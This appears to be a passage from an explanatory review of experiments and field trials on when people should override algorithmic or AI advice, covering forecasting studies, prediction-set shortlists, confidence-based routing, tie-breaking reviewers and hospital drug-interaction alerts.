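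In the second round of a further experiment with 818 people, those who adjusted the model's test-score forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average. Those who used the model unaltered missed by 18.2, a difference that could easily be chance. People who adjusted the forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method in this round, so some of the differences may reflect the kinds of people who chose each method.

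These figures allow a rough estimate of when letting people adjust a model's forecasts a little reduces the average error. Suppose the model is off by 18.2 percentiles and people alone by 24.5. If only 32% of people use a model they cannot change, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5, or about 22.5. If 76% use it because they can adjust it, the average error stays below 22.5 as long as the adjusted forecasts are off by less than 21.8, which is 3.6 percentiles worse than the model alone. Forbidding overrides can likewise raise the joint error rate by leading people to stop using the tool.

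The argument depends on people being able to drop the model. In the first round of the same experiment, the researchers assigned each person a method at random, and nobody could drop the model. People who had to use it unaltered made smaller errors than people who could adjust it freely, and did about as well as people who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles. So when everyone has to use the model anyway, these results give no reason to expect that freedom to adjust it will improve accuracy.

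Letting people adjust the forecasts may still improve goodwill. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process, and 30% of them chose to use the model unaltered in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this comparison may be flawed, because the people who could not adjust anything made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so had no chance to discover how hard the task was.

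The wish for some control does not seem to be specific to algorithms. In another of their experiments, letting people make small adjustments raised the share willing to use the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

A small cap on adjustments is hard to apply to many of the decisions people argue about. A doctor, for example, cannot adjust "do not prescribe" by two percentiles. A cap also blocks the large corrections needed when a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues mention research by Robert Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A small cap in those companies would have prevented the useful adjustments.

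### Trust before and after visible errors

People are often willing to listen to an algorithm they have not yet seen fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others from people. When guessing someone's weight from a photograph, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. Advice attributed to an algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted the rank of pop songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive, although researchers who study decision-making had expected the opposite for attraction.

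Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without showing anyone how accurate the forecasts were. 88% of people chose the model's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. This is consistent with the 2015 results, in which people who had seen no errors either favoured the model or were about evenly divided. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people start out fairly trusting of a model and trust it less after seeing it make mistakes.

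People can trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust it too little. In one test, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, so the most accurate response was to adopt it. They moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Seventy American national security professionals, who made forecasts for their jobs more often than the general public, also gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 lay people recruited online.

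If people lose trust in an algorithm because they see it make mistakes, mistakes that nobody sees should reduce trust much less. People could therefore resist a tool too much where its errors are obvious and too little where they are hidden, whatever its overall accuracy.

Most of this research used simple statistical models, but in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They randomly assigned 577 American adults to watch the tool fail one, three or five times in ten attempts. The participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

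A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, people bid too little for the 90% accurate tool, and they lowered their bids by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability. Still, how little bids changed suggests that designers cannot count on people to override a 90% accurate AI much less often than a 50% accurate one.

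Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because AI systems that fail at simple things seem less predictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had no human alternative to bid on, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more forgiving of a person.

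### When people improve on the AI

How much people trust an AI matters less than whether they trust it on the right cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), mentioned earlier, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary.

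People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are directly relevant to overriding an AI.

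Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks that one research team ran using the same type of screen and the same pool of participants.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the earlier formula, detrimental overrides outnumbered corrective ones by 4 in every 100 decisions about hotel reviews. In the bird task, corrective overrides outnumbered detrimental ones by 17 in every 100. A form that halved both kinds of override would raise accuracy on the reviews from 69% to 71% but lower it on the birds from 90% to 81.5%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a rule based only on its accuracy would have set the same friction for both, which would have been wrong for one of them. The rule would also need to account for how good people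 are at the task.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. That would explain the pattern, but their analysis did not test it directly. They found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence, or from the type of participant. Results varied enormously between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, so the averages may not hold for any particular workplace. As AI systems improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel review task.

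There are exceptions even in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems tended to make different errors. Pooling separate diagnoses this way uses the human's knowledge without asking anyone to decide whether to override the AI's answer.

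### From the laboratory to the workplace

Participants in the forecasting experiments were mostly students and people recruited online, and a bad forecast cost them a few dollars at most. Nobody else suffered for it, and no manager or court asked them to explain it. Higher stakes might make people think harder about each override, or make them follow the AI because that seems safer for them. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

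The participants could also refuse to use the model, which many workers cannot do. A hospital doctor usually cannot decide whether the prescribing software runs, so a ban on overrides would not lead the doctor to abandon it the way many participants abandoned the model. But if the software allows it, a doctor who has lost faith in it can dismiss its warnings without reading them. The hospital would then record the software as in use while its advice had almost no effect.

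## Experiments that restrict overriding or route cases by the AI's confidence

A hospital that doesn't want doctors to dismiss good warnings unread could let them pick only from answers that the AI rates as plausible, or let the AI decide alone whenever it is confident. Researchers have tested both approaches online with thousands of people. They have also made it harder to agree with the AI, and calculated what would happen if a second person settled every disagreement.

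### Choosing from the AI's shortlist

A prediction set is an AI's shortlist of plausible answers for a case. For example, someone sorting photographs into 16 categories might see three possible categories instead of a single suggestion. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better when they must choose from the shortlist or when they may also choose other answers.

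They built the shortlists with a method called conformal prediction, which uses the AI's record on checked cases to decide which answers to include. Their image classifier gave each category, such as bear, boat or oven, a score between 0 and 1. They set aside 120 photographs and noted how far the classifier's score for the correct category fell short of 1, so a score of 0.98 was a shortfall of 0.02.

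To make the shortlist contain the right answer about 95% of the time, a designer sorts the 120 shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the 115th. If that shortfall is 0.97, the shortlist for a new photograph includes every category that scores at least 0.03. A clear picture of a boat may get a shortlist of one category, while a murky picture may get six.

Coverage is the share of shortlists that contain the right answer. Higher coverage requires longer lists, which leave people a harder choice. The 95% is an average over all photographs, and it holds only if new photographs resemble the 120 used to set the threshold.

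In the experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about distorted photographs. In the strict version they could choose only from the shortlist, which amounts to a hard stop. In the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick any category, which is closer to a soft stop. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. People did better under the strict version than the lenient one at every coverage level that gave competitive results.

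Letting people choose an answer outside the AI's list can raise accuracy when the list lacks the right answer, but it can lower accuracy when the list contains it. At 95% coverage, the list contains the right answer 19 times as often as it lacks it. Suppose people find the right answer in half of the cases where the list lacks it, which adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. They lose that gain if they also go outside the list in about 26 of every 1,000 cases where it contains the right answer and they would otherwise have chosen it.

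Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people using the lenient version chose the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they chose a wrong answer when the right one was listed. This doesn't fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the strict version would have allowed them too. The direct comparison of the two versions' accuracy is better evidence that people could not tell when to choose an answer outside the list.

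The strict version is more accurate, but it makes some errors impossible to correct. At 95% coverage, the correct answer is missing from the options in five cases in a hundred, and unless people can record an objection, the designers may never hear about these cases. A doctor who knew a decisive fact that wasn't in the record could not use it to choose an excluded answer. The participants had no such facts, because they knew only what they could see in each photograph. If the photographs later came from a different camera, coverage could fall without anyone noticing, and under the strict rule people would be certain to err whenever the correct answer was missing.

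Choosing the right amount of restriction requires data on how people choose. With 120 checked photographs there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many decisions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduced the number needed by assuming that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. They could then infer from one decision what would have happened under many other thresholds. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual decision, but on average people did choose better from shorter lists, except with very easy photographs.

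Even a well-chosen threshold may not give the best lists. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person often confuses the most likely answer with the other two, but never confuses those two with each other. A list of all three gives 49% accuracy. Leaving out the most likely answer raises accuracy to 60%, because the person then always chooses correctly when either of the other two is right.

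So the best restriction depends on which answers people confuse, which can't be determined from the AI's confidence alone. But a hospital would struggle to justify hiding the most probable diagnosis from a doctor, especially since, in the example, hiding it guarantees an error in the 40% of cases where it is correct. De Toni and colleagues tested their improved lists in simulations, not with people.

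The doctor could also make the first list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) develops an approach in which a person proposes possible answers and the AI may then add or remove some. The designer sets two limits. When the person's list contains the right answer, the AI may drop it in at most, say, 2% of cases. When the list lacks the right answer, the AI must add it in at least, say, 70% of cases.

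In the simplest version, a single exchange, the best way to meet both limits is to use one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for answers the person left out. A hospital could therefore put the burden of proof on the AI by requiring much stronger grounds to strike out a doctor's diagnosis than to keep it. Noorani and colleagues extended this method to longer conversations and tested it with simulated doctors and with real people solving picture puzzles. The system kept to the limits even as people's behaviour changed, and tightening or loosening the limits shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways. However, the system must be given the right answer after every case to adjust its thresholds, and hospitals often find out the right answer much later or never.

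### Letting the AI decide where it is confident

Shortlists still require a person to look at every case. Under selective automation, the AI decides alone where it is confident and sends the other cases to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how a designer can use a single curve to work out how confident the AI should be before it decides alone.

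Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. People who always follow it answer "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so they are right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The curve V(x) shows how often people are right when they see x and then decide for themselves. Where V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x, people's overrides do more harm than good.

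Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database annotators built from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance to win more. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not search the web.

People who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, but they were right on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the AI was right 50% of the time. People did worse than the AI alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

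That September, about 2,000 other people tried five designs, judging eight statements under each. In the designs in the last two rows of the table, the AI decided the statements it was confident about.

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | The AI's probability, rounded to one of three values | 72.5% |
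| The AI | – | 73.3% |
| The AI where confident, people elsewhere | Only the share of true statements among those left to them | 74.7% |
| The AI where confident, people elsewhere | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Results were 2.6 percentage points worse than under the best design when people had the final say on every statement, and 1.6 points worse when the AI did. Both differences were statistically significant. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came from sending each statement to whichever side was better at judging it.

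The curve estimated in July predicted the results of all five designs to within 1.6 points. An organisation that already shows its staff the AI's probabilities, and later learns the right answers, could estimate its own curve from old records and use it to set a rule for overrides without experimenting with each possible rule.

Participants did worse than the AI mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave each source. A weight of 1 is about right, and a higher weight means reading too much into the evidence. Participants gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

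Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. A participant's own search points to a 70% chance that it is true, and the AI puts the chance at 25%. Combining the two correctly gives a 44% chance, so the answer should be "false". Combining them with the participants' weights gives 62%, so the participant overrides an AI that is probably right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while teaching people to give the AI's probability its full weight would have added only 0.1.

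Professionals may have the opposite problem. In an earlier study of radiologists, the weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly but largely ignored the AI. A form that asks why they are sure of their own reading might therefore help them less than it helps the amateurs, and better proof of the AI's record might help them more.

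Forbidding overrides when the AI was confident lost almost no useful information in this experiment. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical formula using both the AI's probability and the person's answer for every statement would have been right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best design. But anyone could look up these neutral statements, and participants had no private knowledge like that of the doctor who has told a patient to stop taking simvastatin. In a hospital, the forbidden overrides could contain much more information.

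Seeing a confident AI also made people try less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. The reduced effort did little harm to accuracy in this experiment, and the estimates showed no benefit from hiding or blurring the AI's probability on the statements left to people.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that year, with web access. They combined the 2024 curve with the new model's probabilities instead of recruiting new participants. This assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever AI it comes from.

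| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, web access |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's probability and decide everything | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides where confident, people elsewhere | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, letting people decide everything would lower the score by more than three points. Sending them only the uncertain statements would still raise it, but by less than half a point. On most of those statements, people are only slightly better than the AI. The model may also be more accurate than its score indicates. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

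Even that small gain may be an overestimate. In the second experiment, people who didn't see the AI's probability did slightly better on statements the AI was confident about, so some of the same statements were hard for both. If the few statements on which a much better model still has low confidence are also unusually hard for people, the 2024 curve overstates how much people would add.

Selective automation, like the strict shortlist, leaves some errors that nobody can correct. If the AI decides alone whenever it is at least 90% sure, as many as one in ten of those decisions could be wrong, and no person would see them. The experiments show that people would have introduced more errors than they corrected, but this depends on the AI's probabilities staying calibrated.

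### Sending people the cases an AI is unsure about

People who check the work of AI systems face the same choice, and it is becoming more pressing because developers use human ratings to train and evaluate models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested ways to combine human ratings with those of an AI checker. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate.

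The AI checker searched the web, picked out evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several raters on 80.6%.

On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on this same set of sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

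Jain and colleagues then looked for ways to help people with the uncertain sentences. They gave different parts of the AI checker's output to separate groups, which averaged 72 people each. They counted a form of help as causing over-reliance if it made people less accurate than unaided raters on sentences the checker got wrong.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
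|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
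| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |

Explanations that gave evidence, reasoning and a verdict were the most persuasive. With them, people were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly. But the AI was wrong on about 40% of these uncertain sentences, and people's lower accuracy on those cancelled most of the gain. Quotations from web pages, without the AI's interpretation, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. On these results, an AI that is unsure should meet its burden of proof by showing people the evidence and letting them draw the conclusion.

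The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used the majority vote of raters who saw this evidence. After the same pool of raters had practised, individual raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their ratings of the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made those ratings significantly worse. Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped, giving 90.3% accuracy overall. A design that suits new staff may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

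*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit in a wider test, with questions on science, facts, long documents and whether an AI was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so it cannot show whether the 0.4-point gain was real.

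People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers could have added far more. The AI's confidence could not be used to identify those questions, because it was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious weakness for overseeing AI, since people there did nearly as well as the model, or slightly better, on two of the three sets of questions, and often noticed different warning signs.

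People also did worse than the AI on the questions where it was least sure, getting 28.4% right compared with the AI's 37.7%. In the DeepMind study, however, people did much better than the AI on such cases. A rule that makes overriding easier whenever the AI is unsure needs evidence that people can do better on those cases.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, each with an explanation. This raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, mostly by getting them to accept correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

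In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people mainly about those it was unsure of. This did not help with the deception questions. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote sub-questions about the gardening advice and never asked whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. People who can answer only the questions an AI selects cannot raise one it missed, just as people with a strict shortlist cannot supply a missing answer.

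All the participants in this study were lay people, and experts might have added more on the science questions.

### Making it harder to agree

Cognitive forcing puts extra work on people who are about to accept an AI's answer. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and think. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), Zana Buçinca and colleagues brought it to AI advice in an influential 2021 experiment. The forcing designs in that experiment reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

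Newer AI systems often produce a plan and a long draft instead of a single answer, which gives people much more to check. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing in this setting with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Before they could review the AI's draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

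Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without raising mental load. Combining it with "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so designers who choose prompts by user preference may pick the less effective one.

Reducing over-reliance does not necessarily reduce errors, because a prompt that makes people doubt everything will lead them to reject good answers as well as bad ones. Forcing is therefore most likely to help on cases where the AI is unsure and people have shown they can do better. Writing tasks rarely have a single right answer, so the results may not carry over to a choice between two diagnoses.

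### Letting a second person break the tie

The simplest way to stop an AI from influencing a person's judgement is to hide its answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Neither side carries the burden of proof, since the first person doesn't have to justify disagreeing with the AI but can't prevail without the second person's support.

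Let p<sub>H</sub> be the chance that a person is right and p<sub>AI</sub> the chance that the AI is right. If all three make independent errors and both people are equally good, then

accuracy = p<sub>H</sub> p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub> (1 − p<sub>AI</sub>) p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>) p<sub>AI</sub> p<sub>H</sub>.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with the AI. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the total is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. This is higher than the 91.5% the selective group reached without friction in the earlier table, but lower than the 93.8% it reached with friction that deterred mainly bad overrides.

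The formula implies that the procedure beats the AI alone only if the square of the odds that a person is right is greater than the odds that the AI is right. A person who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which square to 16. An AI that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the tie-breaker helps. Once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, its odds exceed 16 to 1, and two such people who both disagree with it are probably wrong. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the procedure would lower accuracy to 95%.

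Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, detecting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI help and worked out what each pair would have decided together with the AI. They compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

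The tie-breaker did better in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average, because people rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people with advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right more often than wrong, so using a tie-breaker gained more correct answers than it lost.

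The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, which is too optimistic because two people often make the same mistake on a hard case. On average, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21 of every 100 cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13. With the rates above, tie-breakers would correct about 6 of the AI's errors and overturn about 6 of its right answers. This rough calculation suggests that the procedure did about as well as the AI alone on average, while people who had the final say did worse. A tie-breaker would help an organisation that must keep people in charge, but might not help one that is free to automate.

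The procedure works best when people are good at the task but bad at telling when the AI's advice is right. It works badly when the tie-breaker is close to guessing. Without help, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. In seven comparisons on that task, people saw the AI's output with explanations or a statement of its accuracy. In three of the seven, they did better than the procedure would have. On that task, a person who accepted more of the AI's advice would have done at least as well as the procedure, without needing a second person.

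The choice of tie-breaker also matters. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, using a tie-breaker from the most accurate third made accuracy 5.6 to 17 points higher than that of people with AI advice, depending on how good the first person was. Using one from the least accurate third made it 1 to 3.3 points lower. Berger and colleagues suggest that hospitals could reserve senior doctors for this role. Those doctors would still have many cases to decide, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

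In practice, the second doctor might also be less independent than in these calculations. The people whose judgements settled the ties had seen the cases in the ordinary way and did not know that anyone disagreed. A senior doctor who receives only disputed cases knows that each one is difficult, and may be able to guess which answer came from the AI.

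## Field trials that blocked, taxed or removed the override

In the online experiments, participants had no private knowledge of the cases and lost very little when a rule blocked a right answer. In a hospital, the blocked answer may be the drug that a patient needs today. Two trials of stronger warnings began a week apart in August 2006, among doctors in training and nurse practitioners at University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The warning in one trial blocked a dangerous pair of drugs unless the prescriber took an inconvenient extra step, usually a phone call, while the warning in the other only prompted the prescriber for a reason.

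### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Warfarin keeps blood from clotting, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led both trials, called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine. The hospitals normally accepted the order and had a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the risk. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) kept this practice for a randomly chosen half of 1,981 clinicians. For the other half, the software blocked the order, and the prescriber usually had to phone the pharmacy to place it.

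Both groups could talk to a pharmacist, so the main difference was who had to start the conversation. In the control group, the prescription stood unless the pharmacist phoned and persuaded the prescriber, whereas the block stopped it unless the prescriber acted. The block also gave an earlier warning, but few field trials come this close to changing only the burden of proof.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group where a block would have appeared. The gap may overstate the effect, because a pharmacist's phone call half an hour later would have come too late to count. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

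A response counted as "desired" if the clinician gave way, whether or not the patient needed the drug. Detrimental adherence, which ended the trial, therefore counted as a success.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the wording of the alert. The alert prohibited the combination except when a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the clinician had to contact the pharmacy. The software also accepted the order if the clinician entered the reason as preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. But the alert did not mention this option, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

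The alert made no exception for patients who urgently needed warfarin. Its only instruction was to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that clinicians tried again within ten minutes after 83 of the blocks, and that 78 of those attempts were for warfarin.

Four patients did not get a drug when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one and three days late. A phone call could have released any of these orders. This option failed because it depended on a busy clinician deciding to call, and the two clinicians ordering warfarin had read a message that seemed to rule out any exception.

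Strom and Schinnar found no infection or clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. But the 194 blocks involved only 52 patients, so nearly 8% of those patients had treatment delayed or omitted. The block would have been a net benefit only if it had spared more than four of the 52 an equally serious harm. Nobody knows whether it did, because finding out would require reviewing what happened to the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

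The hospitals' ethics board at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical. It agreed only on condition that the researchers checked for harm every month. The researchers found the delays through those checks, and the board stopped the trial a few weeks short of its planned seven months. A hospital that had installed the same block without monthly checks would have seen only the fourfold rise in desired responses.

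The hospitals went back to having pharmacists phone. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, where no alternative is acceptable, such as when a doctor orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The odds formula from earlier supports his advice, because it implies that a block is safest where almost nothing a doctor might know would make the order right.

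### Asking for a reason

Warfarin is also risky when taken with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen. In the University of Pennsylvania's trial registration, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the researchers predicted that clinicians who had to pause and enter a reason would be significantly less likely to prescribe the two together. The control group saw a standard commercial warning that needed no response.

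*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) did not find the predicted benefit. Among 1,963 clinicians, the desired response followed 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of the passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the alert that required a reason, but the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. About three-quarters of alerts failed to stop the order even when clinicians had to enter a reason to go ahead.

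The two trials concerned different drugs, so they do not establish that phone calls change behaviour and typing does not. Clinicians may have had better reasons to combine warfarin with a painkiller than with the antibiotic, and typing a reason has worked elsewhere.

In 2016, *JAMA* published a trial led by Daniella Meeker that tested "accountable justification" in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for an illness antibiotics do not help, such as a cold, acute bronchitis or flu, the software prompted the clinician to write a justification, which went into the patient's record. Other practices received suggestions of alternative treatments, or emails comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. Some received a combination, and others none of the three. All 248 clinicians received some education about the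 prescribing guidelines.

| | Antibiotic rate at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, perhaps by chance |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Part of the effect of accountable justification may come from the reminder rather than from writing a reason. The NSAID trial isolated the effect of requiring a reason by comparing an alert that required one with a passive alert. In the antibiotic trial, however, the control practices had no prompt. Practices where the software suggested alternatives improved by only two points less than those where clinicians had to give a reason, and both estimates are imprecise.

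Still, there is good reason to expect a written justification to work better for antibiotics. The researchers excluded patients with other conditions that might complicate the decision, and the guidelines rarely support an antibiotic for the remaining patients. A clinician who prescribes one anyway has little justification to write down, and colleagues may later read it in the patient's record. This requirement resembles the selective friction described earlier.

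The habit did not last once the prompt was removed. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that in the year after the researchers ended the interventions, the prescribing rate in the accountable justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%. The rate in control practices fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had received the emails kept most of their improvement and still prescribed significantly less than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, and that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. All the clinicians were volunteers, so less willing colleagues might react differently.

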